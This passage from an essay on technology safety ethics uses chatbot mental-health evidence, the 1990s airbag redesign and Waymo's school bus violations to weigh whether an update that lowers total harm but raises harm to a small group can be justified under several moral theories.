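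Evidence on other purpose-built chatbots supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI in Mental Health Care* describes possible benefits of two, Woebot and Wysa, for depression and anxiety. It calls the evidence on conversational AI preliminary because most of it comes from feasibility and observational studies.

The trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, but it can't show whether ChatGPT is better than nothing, because it had no group that went without ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, so the trial could compare different ways of using ChatGPT.

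Human help is a harder standard to meet. In a 2025 study led by Jared Moore at Stanford University, therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time to messages that showed symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts, and the chatbots did worse. Those chatbots are now old, and the therapists were answering written messages, which is not how they normally work. Still, for somebody who has a therapist, the relevant comparison is with that therapist, and a chatbot that replaces the therapist could do harm even if it is better than waiting for treatment.

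The evidence of harm comes mainly from patients' records and case reports. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group at Aarhus University later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, most often by reinforcing delusions. They also found patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness or for companionship.

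The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000, but this figure doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot. The records must have missed cases because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and many of the patients may never have used one. If a tenth of the patients had, the 38 would be 0.7% of users. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, roughly 25% to 50% of people in surveys use these chatbots for mental health, depending on the group surveyed, but there are hardly any such figures for patients.

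Records like these cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot either. People who are becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as one of several factors that affected how the patient behaved and took part in treatment, not as the main cause of the illness. That seems the most plausible account of many such cases, and if it is right, the chatbot's answers still matter.

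Clinicians also describe harm that develops slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. A four-week trial with a symptom questionnaire at the end could miss this harm if it affects one participant in a thousand.

People with depression or anxiety probably benefit from a well-designed chatbot when the alternative is no treatment. There is no comparable trial for people prone to psychosis or mania, and the limited evidence suggests harm. A developer that reports a benefit for "people with mental health conditions" is averaging these two groups, and the second is much smaller.

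None of this evidence can justify an update that makes a chatbot worse in a crisis. If the old version already relieves some people's depression, that relief is not a reason to release the new one, since people would have had it anyway. Only additional relief, if there is any, counts in favor of the release.

### Airbags in the 1990s

The same problem arose with car airbags, for which there are good counts of both the benefits and the deaths. By November 1997, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that airbags had saved about 2,620 people. Its investigators had also confirmed 87 deaths that airbags caused in low-speed crashes, most of which the victims should have survived. Forty-nine of the dead were children, and many of the others were short women who sat close to the steering wheel.

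An airbag has to inflate in less than a twentieth of a second, so it comes out with great force. It does little harm to someone who hits it when it is nearly full. But a baby in a rear-facing seat had its head a few inches from the dashboard, and an unbelted child slid forward when the driver braked. In both cases the bag hit the child's head and neck while it was still expanding.

Airbags had saved about 30 people for each person they killed, but they did not make children in the front seat safer. *Reductions in Deaths in Frontal Crashes Among Right Front Passengers in Vehicles Equipped With Passenger Air Bags* (Braver et al., 1997) compared cars that had airbags on both sides with cars that had one only for the driver. In frontal crashes, the passenger airbag lowered the risk of death by 18% for front-seat passengers as a whole but raised it by 34% for children under ten.

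Much of the danger airbags posed to children came from the decision to design them for unbelted men. NHTSA's standard required airbags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. That made sense in 1984, when only about one in seven Americans wore a seat belt, but stopping an unbelted man takes a powerful airbag. European manufacturers generally designed airbags for people wearing seat belts, so they could make them smaller and gentler.

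NHTSA warned parents to put children in the back seat, and in November 1996 it ordered more prominent warning labels. Labels were quick and cheap, but they relied on every driver reading and following them on every trip. In March 1997, NHTSA allowed carmakers to pass an easier test, which let them reduce the force of their airbags by about 20% to 35%. From January 1998, it let owners have a switch fitted to turn an airbag off if they applied and showed that someone in the car was at special risk, such as a driver who couldn't sit at least ten inches from the wheel.

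Finally, in May 2000, NHTSA issued a rule that added airbag tests with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. Carmakers could meet it with sensors that turned the airbag off when a child was in the seat, or with an airbag that inflated gently enough to be safe at close range. They phased in the new designs between the 2004 and 2007 model years.

NHTSA had worried that weaker airbags could lead to more deaths among other people, especially large adults without belts. In 2006 its statistician Charles Kahane compared the airbags redesigned for the 1998 and 1999 models with earlier ones. In *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, he found that the risk of death for children in the front passenger seat had fallen by about 45%, while drivers and older passengers were as well protected as before. By 2008 NHTSA had counted more than 290 deaths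 caused by airbags in low-speed crashes, nearly 90% of them in vehicles made before 1998. It estimated that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017.

Carmakers should not have waited until 2000 to install airbags, since thousands more people would have died. But for several years the debate compared the existing airbag with no airbag, which made it easy to conclude that some children would have to die so that many more adults could live. Comparing it with a weaker airbag that engineers could already make would have shown that most of this trade-off was unnecessary. Some of it remained, because even the redesigned airbags killed a few people. A developer whose system has a known failure mode should therefore add a sixth baseline to the usual five: the best version it could build with reasonable extra work.

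### Waymo and school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. It has one of the best safety records of any system of this kind, but it also has a failure mode that mainly endangers children.

The evidence on Waymo's overall safety record no longer comes only from Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a study of 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower. Waymo's own analysis of 270 million miles through June 2026 found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 82% compared with its human benchmark, and 93% fewer crashes that injured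 pedestrians.

About half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones, so IIHS had to leave out most of Waymo's reports to make a fair comparison. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, Texas. The Austin sample was small, so the 4% difference may be due to chance, but the study still gives no independent evidence of a benefit in the city where most of the known school bus incidents took place.

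Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release of August 20, 2025. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software then classified some cars as blocking the bus and needing to move. On this account, the update left children near school buses worse off than they were with the previous software, even if Waymo's cars were still better than human drivers.

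In a letter dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Five of the passes happened after November 5, when Waymo had written that a software update was in place. Some of these may have involved cars still running the old software, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until November 17.

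Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (quoted in Futurism's *Straight Bussin*). NHTSA, which had been investigating since October, also emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Tanya Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On December 5 Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which eventually covered 3,067 vehicles and consisted of the update it had already installed. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. That figure covers every kind of street and pedestrian, so it is weak evidence about children getting off a bus.

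The violations continued. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. An official told School Transportation News that the district recorded "another two or three violations" afterward. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. On January 14, a Waymo vehicle passed a bus on a route for students with special needs.

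*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one of these incidents in detail. On January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. Four human drivers then went past. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, followed by another human driver.

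Both sides can find support in this incident. People were driving five of the six vehicles that broke the law, and the Waymo car behaved better than any of them until a person gave it a wrong answer. But its violation had a different cause from the one Waymo had given in its recall. If cars can illegally pass a bus for several reasons, fixing one cause will not stop the violations, and the developer should not treat the failure as fixed until they stop.

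Another violation followed on March 25, according to Talk 1370, an Austin radio station. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has yet reached a conclusion. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations don't count violations that nobody caught.

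Nobody has published the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, which would show whether Waymo is better than human drivers at obeying this law. School Transportation News reports about 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, including roughly 20 by Waymo. If both numbers cover the same place and period, Waymo's cars did worse than average unless they accounted for at least 1 in 350 of all encounters with stopped buses. The safety engineer Philip Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo was "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers, but he does not show his calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo claims that its cars do better than human drivers, but it has not published its evidence.

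The case for continuing is that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. If Waymo stops for eight hours a day, many of its passengers will ride with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. The IIHS study found average rates of 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo. At those rates, each million miles moved to human drivers would add about three crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data, not isolated incidents. One reader made a similar argument to Koopman, asking whether many fewer deaths overall would justify more danger in a few rare situations.

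None of the incidents led to a collision, and Waymo points out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This is somewhat reassuring, but by the rule of three, zero collisions in about two dozen passes is compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The true rate is probably far lower, given how rarely Waymo's cars hit pedestrians elsewhere, but two dozen passes are too few to show that.

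Koopman argued for a pause. Waymo had wrongly told the public that the problem was fixed, and he said a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license. He also said that, short of a full stop, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route the cars around school buses. The district's request covered only certain hours in one city.

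| Compared with | Everyone on the road | Children near school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 68% fewer reportable crashes in four cities, no clear difference in Austin | Disputed, and no published rate per encounter |
| Waymo's previous software | No published comparison | Worse from August 2025, by Waymo's own account of the fault |
| Waymo with a pause at school hours | Some trips move to human drivers | No passes by Waymo's cars during those hours |

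On these facts, the case for a temporary pause in Austin was stronger than the case against it, at least from late November 2025 until Waymo could show that the violations had stopped. The benefit of Waymo's cars across the country is a very good reason not to ban them, but the district had asked only for a pause. To justify refusing, Waymo would have needed to show that its cars prevented more harm in Austin during school hours than they risked, and it published no such comparison. Its case would be much stronger if the lull in reported violations since March lasted through a full school year.

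### A limit for every category of road user

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an expert group advising the European Commission, recommends that automated vehicles reduce physical harm overall, or at least not increase it, compared with conventional driving. It also recommends that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, be put at greater risk. Under this second condition, a large improvement in passenger safety would not justify increasing the risk to cyclists. The airbags of the early 1990s would have failed a similar test because they put children in the front seat at greater risk.

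The rule is advisory and isn't binding in Texas or anywhere else, but it shows what a developer would have to measure. The result depends largely on how the developer defines the categories. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, so it easily meets the rule if the category is pedestrians, but nobody knows whether it does if the category is children getting on and off school buses. If the categories are too narrow, there will be so many that a few groups look worse off by chance, and no system could meet the rule. The sensible course is to define a category around each known failure mode. Waymo would then have had to report on children near school buses once it knew its cars were passing the buses.

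The expert group chose human driving as its baseline. A company whose cars are far safer than human drivers could therefore release an update that doubled the danger to cyclists and still comply, as long as cyclists remained safer than they are among human drivers. Preventing this would take a second requirement, that no category of road user should become less safe than it was with the software already on the road.

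## Whether gains to many can justify grave harm to a few

The update in the invented example causes about 5 more serious injuries a year among people in crisis and prevents about 21 among other people. A developer who thinks the prevented injuries justify the added ones is relying on *aggregation*, which means adding up many people's claims so that together they outweigh the claims of a few. Philosophers disagree about when this is acceptable, and their positions lead to different conclusions about the update.

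### Adding up the harm

The simplest position is to count every serious injury equally and choose the option with the fewest. On this view, the developer should release the update because it cuts the total from 52.0 injuries a year to 36.4, even though more of the remaining injuries fall on people in crisis. Utilitarians reason this way about well-being in general.

Critics object that this reasoning, taken far enough, would let trivial benefits outweigh a life. The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts this in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some very large number of mild headaches. He reasons that enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough cases of a slightly smaller harm are worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If every step holds, and if "worse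 than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these premises, and someone who rejects the first step must hold that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

Norcross also notes that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives. Its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet most people do not think the government has a duty to impose one. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he similarly argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. He adds that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. Together, these judgments imply that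 one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replied that the main 1997 argument depends on a false assumption and that the everyday comparison is dubious. The argument from small risks is also weaker when applied to a product release. Somebody who accepts a tiny risk of death to avoid a headache gets the benefit themselves, but in the invented example, people in crisis bear the extra risk and nearly all the benefit goes to others.

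However, the case for the update requires only the claim that 21 serious injuries are worse than 5 similar ones. This claim is weaker than Norcross's conclusion, and many people who would never trade a life for headaches believe it.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes another argument by Derek Parfit for adding up gains across people. Suppose we always gave one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, if everyone got the year once, each person would gain 525,600 minutes but miss out on a million, one for every other person's turn. Everyone would end up almost eleven months worse off. A rule that seems to benefit the individual in each case can therefore be bad for everyone when people follow it repeatedly.

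This is a good argument for aggregation when different people lose each time. If a developer released a hundred updates and each one hurt a different small group, most users would probably come out ahead. But if the updates kept making replies worse in a crisis to make them better elsewhere, people prone to psychosis or mania would lose every time, with no gains from other updates to make up for it.

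### Priority to the worse off

A developer can accept adding up but give more weight to injuries among people who are already badly off. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*. If an injury to someone in crisis counts w times as much as an injury to someone else, the update is justified when

20.8 > w × 5.2, or w < 4.

With a weight of 3, the harm to people in crisis counts as 15.6 injuries and the update is still worth releasing, but with a weight of 5 it counts as 26 and the developer should hold the update back.

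It is hard to say whether 4 is too high. One common formula makes the moral value of a small gain proportional to 1/uᵏ, where u is the person's level of well-being and k sets how strongly we favor the worse off. If k is 1, people in crisis would have to be a quarter as well off as the others for their injuries to count four times as much. If k is 2, they would have to be half as well off, which is easy to believe of someone having a psychotic episode. But the idea that the worse off have priority doesn't determine k, and nobody can measure well-being precisely enough to say that one person has half as much as another.

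Priority for the worse off can justify blocking the update only if people in crisis are worse off than the particular users it would save from dangerous medical errors, not just worse off than the average user. Many of these users are ill, frightened or in pain when they ask their question. If they are as badly off as the people in crisis, the extra weight applies to both groups and cancels out.

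Other reasons for a high weight are less convincing. Injuries among people in crisis might be more severe, but the developer should include that severity in its estimate of the harm, and raising the weight as well would count it twice. People in crisis already face a far higher risk of injury from bad replies than other users do, but this matters only if it makes their lives go worse overall. A stronger reason is that they cannot easily protect themselves, since they may trust a reply that other people would ignore.

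Giving priority to the worse off also doesn't answer the original objection to adding up gains and harms across people. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that any view that gives the worse off a large but finite weight still allows enough headaches to outweigh a death, though the number required is higher.

Since nobody can establish the correct weight, a developer would do better to state the weight at which its decision would change. Someone reviewing the update could then consider the hard but definite question of whether an injury to a person in crisis should count more than four times as much as an injury to a sick person who got bad medical advice.

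### Limits on adding up

John Taurek rejected adding up different people's losses. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines having a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. Most people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six would lose one life, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as large. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, and in his view lives do not add up either. He would flip a coin to give each person an even chance, even if there were fifty people on one side.

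Applied to the update, this would mean flipping a coin between 5 injuries and 21. Few people could accept that, and Taurek's argument for it has a weak point. He reasons that David may keep the drug for himself if he owns it, so another owner may give it to David. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asked whether the person whose arm is at stake might differ from the bystander. It seems obvious that they do, because people may put their own interests first to some extent, but a bystander's own arm is not at stake, so the bystander should compare the two losses impartially. A developer choosing between two groups of its users is in a position like the bystander's.

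T. M. Scanlon proposed a more moderate limit. In his best-known case, which Politika retells, equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match, and to free him at once it would have to interrupt the match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything remotely comparable to what he is suffering.

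Voorhoeve turned this kind of judgment into a rule that allows some claims to be added together. He called it "Aggregate Relevant Claims" in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Weaker claims count against the strongest competing claim only if they are close enough to it in strength. The decision-maker then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of the claims that count.

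To decide what is close enough, Voorhoeve asks what a person could decently choose for themselves. Someone may use their own money to prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to prevent their own headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers. 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% would prevent the lesser harm in both if it affected enough people. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample does not represent the general public.

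Voorhoeve's rule is vulnerable to Norcross's ladder. Neighboring harms are close in strength, so the rule allows each step but rules out the conclusion the steps lead to. The choice between two options can then depend on which other options are available. Critics find this implausible, and some also suspect that Voorhoeve designed the rule to give the answers he wanted. He replies that the test of what a person could decently choose gives the rule an independent basis, and that a good moral theory should fit the judgments people are most confident about. His reply to the suspicion is reasonable. The dependence on other options is a drawback, but it seems less serious than letting headaches outweigh a life.

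The limit makes a big difference when the many gain only convenience. Suppose the update left medical answers unchanged but saved each of the 10 million users one minute a week. That would add up to 520 million minutes a year, or about 190 years for each additional serious injury. Someone who adds up all the benefits and harms might find that a good trade. On Voorhoeve's rule, the saved time can't outweigh the injuries at all, because nobody could decently choose to save themselves a minute a week rather than prevent a stranger's serious injury. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.1 Instant's warmer tone, if that tone seriously harmed people prone to emotional dependence.

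With serious injuries on both sides, the limit does much less. A person whom a medical error would injure has a claim about as strong as that of a person whom a bad reply would injure. Voorhoeve's rule therefore lets the developer compare 21 injuries with 5, and it favors the update unless people in crisis are enough worse off to reach the weight of 4. (He applies the rule only to harms with natural causes and certain outcomes, so using it for a chatbot's errors stretches it.)

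However, it matters a great deal whether the developer compares injuries or risks of injury. The update raises a user's risk of serious injury by 1 in 100,000 during a week in crisis and lowers another user's risk by 1 in 25 million. The person in crisis loses 250 times as much as any other user gains, and if claims depend on risks, the other users' claims may be too weak to count.

### Justifying the release to each person

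Under Scanlon's moral theory, *contractualism*, a decision-maker must be able to justify an action to each person it affects. An action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object only on the basis of what would happen to them, so nobody can object that an option produces a smaller total benefit. In practice, this usually means identifying the strongest objection any one person has to each option, then choosing the option for which that objection is weakest.

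Contractualists disagree about whether to judge an objection by a person's prospects before the decision (*ex ante*) or by how people fare afterward (*ex post*). Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a vaccine case, which Rüger (2018) describes and criticizes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In this case, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
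|---|---|
| Leg vaccine | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralyzed |
| Chance vaccine | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| Gene vaccine | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whose genes make the vaccine useless die. Doctors know which children these are |

On the ex post view, the chance vaccine is worse than the leg vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die and each will have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. On this view, the chance and gene vaccines are probably equally bad, since both lead to deaths.

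Frick ranks the chance vaccine first and the gene vaccine last. If a healthy life has a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0, the chance vaccine gives a single child, Ann, an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose it. The same is true of every other child, and afterward the doctors could honestly tell even the parents of those who died that they had done what was best for their child. They could not say this to the 1,000 children they knew the gene vaccine would fail.

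A developer could defend the update in a similar way. If users had no idea which of them would be in crisis, each would have the same chance of gaining or losing, and each person's yearly risk of serious injury would fall by 1 in 641,000. But users differ in how likely they are to have a crisis, and many of them know it.

| Time the user spends in crisis | Effect of the update on yearly risk of serious injury |
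|---|---|
| None | Falls by 1 in 481,000 |
| One week in 19 years (the average) | Falls by 1 in 641,000 |
| One week in about 5 years | No change |
| One week a year | Rises by 1 in 126,000 |
| Every week | Rises by 1 in 1,930 |

Anyone who expects to be in crisis for more than about one week in five years is worse off with the update. A person with a history of mania who expects one such week a year has a stronger objection to the release than any other user has to keeping the old version. On Frick's view, the developer should therefore hold the update back, even though it would reduce the total number of injuries.

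Taurek had described the same problem using an island whose people want to buy an evacuation ship together. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree to send the ship wherever it can save the most people, because this gives each person the best chance. But if most people live in the north, those in the south know that the ship will probably leave them behind. Taurek thinks they would reject the policy if they could, or ask to pay less or receive something in return. Someone with recurrent psychosis is in much the same position as the people in the south.

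The ex ante defense might still hold if nobody could tell at a reasonable cost who would be harmed. Frick considers a version of the vaccine case in which an expensive test could identify the children who would die, and he thinks doctors may give the vaccine without running the test. Rüger finds this hard to accept. If the doctors had tested every child but a computer failure destroyed the results, the same number of children would be certain to die as with the gene vaccine, yet Frick's view, which forbids the gene vaccine, would permit vaccination here.

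Rüger argues the point with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot the one person whose glass won't stop a bullet, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive but suffer disfigurement that lowers the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, we should save her life under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under the ex ante view we should let one person die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

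The objection is particularly serious for a product developer, which can often choose how much to find out. If ignorance made a release easier to justify, the developer would have a reason not to look for the people the release might hurt. Frick's condition about reasonable cost removes part of this incentive. A company that has a detector for conversations about suicide or mania can hardly say that identifying the group is too expensive, and a person with a diagnosis can be identified without a detector. The ex ante defense is strongest for people whose first crisis nobody could have predicted.

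The ex post view avoids rewarding ignorance but gives implausible results for ordinary risks. According to Zameska, it counts the full value of an outcome regardless of how probable it was. When millions of people do something slightly dangerous, such as driving, a few will almost certainly die, so the view seems to forbid any such activity that brings each person only modest benefits. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches by counting the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

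The ex post view does not clearly favor either side in the invented example, because somebody suffers a serious injury whichever version the developer chooses. If the objections are equally strong, a strict comparison of one person with another gives no reason to prefer 5 injuries to 21. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, considers Scanlon's attempt to solve this problem a failure, but argues that a theory focused on individuals can still take numbers into account in some choices. If people in crisis are slightly worse off than those injured by medical errors, their objection is the strongest, and a strict comparison would block the update however many injuries it prevented. That result is hard to accept when the difference is so slight, which is a good reason to let similar claims add up.

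In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) is inclined to agree with Parfit that a reason to help someone can be stronger when that person would otherwise be worse off. He also argues that people have reasons to care about the general effects of living under a principle, including the security it gives them, as well as what happens in a particular case. In one of Parfit's examples, a man could give up an organ, losing a few years of life so that a stranger gains many more. Scanlon replies that if such gifts were compulsory, the stranger could not count on keeping the organ either, because someone who needed it more might come along.

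The developer might act on the principle that it may make a product more dangerous for a small group whenever this reduces injuries overall. Anyone could become ill or disabled and join such a group, so everyone has some reason to want protection against that principle. But everyone also has a reason to want fewer dangerous medical errors, so Scanlon's approach doesn't rule the update out. It does suggest that the developer should consider what users lose when they can no longer rely on a product to stay as safe for them as it was, which the injury figures don't measure.

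### A fair system of risk-taking

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. An absolute right would make ordinary life impossible, because even driving to the shops puts other people at risk. *Risk Ethics* points out that nobody has proposed a credible way to set a probability below which the right lapses, and that it would be strange to set one without considering the benefits. Hansson proposes that others may expose a person to risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, but each also gains from being able to drive.

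On its own, the update fails this condition for people in crisis, because its better medical answers do almost nothing to make up for the worse replies these people get. The developer would have to show that people in crisis benefit from a wider system, such as the chatbot as a whole or a series of updates. That might be possible for people with depression, but the evidence so far does not support it for people prone to psychosis or mania.

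A developer could justify almost any single risk if the "system" includes everything that technology has done for people with mental illness. Taurek considered a similar suggestion, that government policies might benefit everyone in the long run, and despaired of finding a clear argument in it. A stricter reading would include only what the developer controls, over a stated period. The developer could record how each release changes the risk to people in crisis, and allow an increase only if other releases within the same year reduced the risk by more. The update would then be acceptable if, for instance, the developer had already committed to another change that would prevent at least six injuries a year in the same group.

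Uncertainty also matters more under Hansson's condition than it does when the developer simply adds up injuries. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Users can't check the developer's guess about how often a bad reply leads to a serious injury. If the true rate were four times the guess, people in crisis would suffer about 21 additional injuries a year instead of 5. It is unfair to ask them to bear that uncertainty while the developer alone decides how much evidence is enough.

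### What consent and compensation can do

Adults often make a risk acceptable by agreeing to it. For children and people in crisis, agreement does much less.

Norcross considers whether the victims of higher speed limits have chosen the risk they run. Many of them are children who had no say in whether to travel by car, and he doubts that their parents' agreement is enough. People would be just as horrified at killing a child to cure headaches if the child's family had agreed to a random selection. Some adults have no real choice either, because they need a car to reach a shop or a doctor.

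Parents accept serious risks for their children when they agree to an operation, but the child stands to gain from it. A parent's agreement has much less force when a chatbot becomes more dangerous for the child so that adults get better medical answers.

People with recurring crises may be able to weigh the risk when they are well, but the danger arises when they are ill. Someone who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and see no reason to avoid the chatbot. It would make sense to ask such people in advance which version they want to use if they become ill, provided that the developer tells them honestly what it knows about each. A general warning in the terms of service would not give them that choice or information. Advance consent also cannot protect someone who has never had a crisis and does not expect one.

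Scanlon argues that voluntary agreement matters because having a choice lets people protect themselves from burdens they don't want. On this account, a choice is worth little to someone who can't use it for protection. A setting that a distressed user would have to find and switch on may therefore give that user almost no safety, even though the developer can cite it as a safeguard.

Compensation doesn't require the injured person to have made a good decision beforehand, and in the invented example it would be affordable. Suppose the developer paid $1 million for each serious injury caused by a bad reply to someone in crisis. With 15.6 such injuries a year after the update, compensation would cost $15.6 million a year, or $1.56 per user. If the other users gain enough to justify the harm, they surely gain enough to justify this cost.

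The old version caused 10.4 of these injuries a year, so only a third result from the update, and nobody could tell which third. A fund that paid only people who could prove the update had injured them would pay almost nobody. Paying everyone injured by a bad reply would be fairer. Even then, some people would not realize that the chatbot had contributed to their injury, and others would be too ill to make a claim. The developer would have to look for cases itself, and a family or guardian would often have to act for the injured person.

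On the ex ante view, if a release was justified because it improved everybody's prospects, the people it then harms have no special complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view therefore cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. Most people think these victims should be compensated, which is another reason not to judge a release by prospects alone.

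Money cannot make up for a death, and it only partly makes up for a permanent injury. A developer would be wrong to treat a compensation fund as permission to cause harm it could have prevented. The fund is best used to compensate people for the harm that remains after the developer has done what it reasonably can to prevent it.

### Where the positions agree and where they part

Under all of these positions, the developer should remove avoidable harm first. If it could keep the old replies for people in crisis and use the new medical answers for everyone, there would be 31.2 serious injuries a year instead of 36.4, and no group would be worse off than before. Carmakers found such a solution when they made airbags less forceful. A developer that has not looked for a solution like this cannot defend the update by showing that it is better than the old version.

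Most of the positions also agree that convenience cannot justify serious injuries, though someone who adds up every benefit may reject this. They disagree about the update as it stands, when better medical answers really require worse replies in a crisis.

| Position | Should the developer release the update? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all harm | Yes | Harm at least four times the estimate |
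| Give priority to the worse off | Yes, if the weight is below 4 | Evidence that people in crisis are much worse off than those whom medical errors injure |
| Add up only similar claims | Yes, with the same condition on the weight | Benefits that consist only of convenience |
| Ex ante contractualism | No, if people can tell that they are prone to crises | A group that nobody could identify at reasonable cost |
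| Ex post contractualism | Unclear, because there are serious injuries either way | A difference in how badly off the injured people are |
| Hansson's condition | No | A fair system that leaves people in crisis better off overall |

Adding up similar claims, with some extra weight for the worse off, fits ordinary judgments better than adding up all claims or none. On that view, the update is defensible, though not by a large margin, if the developer has seriously tried to keep the old crisis replies and failed. A person with frequent crises would still have a legitimate complaint, even though the update lowers total harm. The developer would owe that person continued work on the problem and compensation for any injury.

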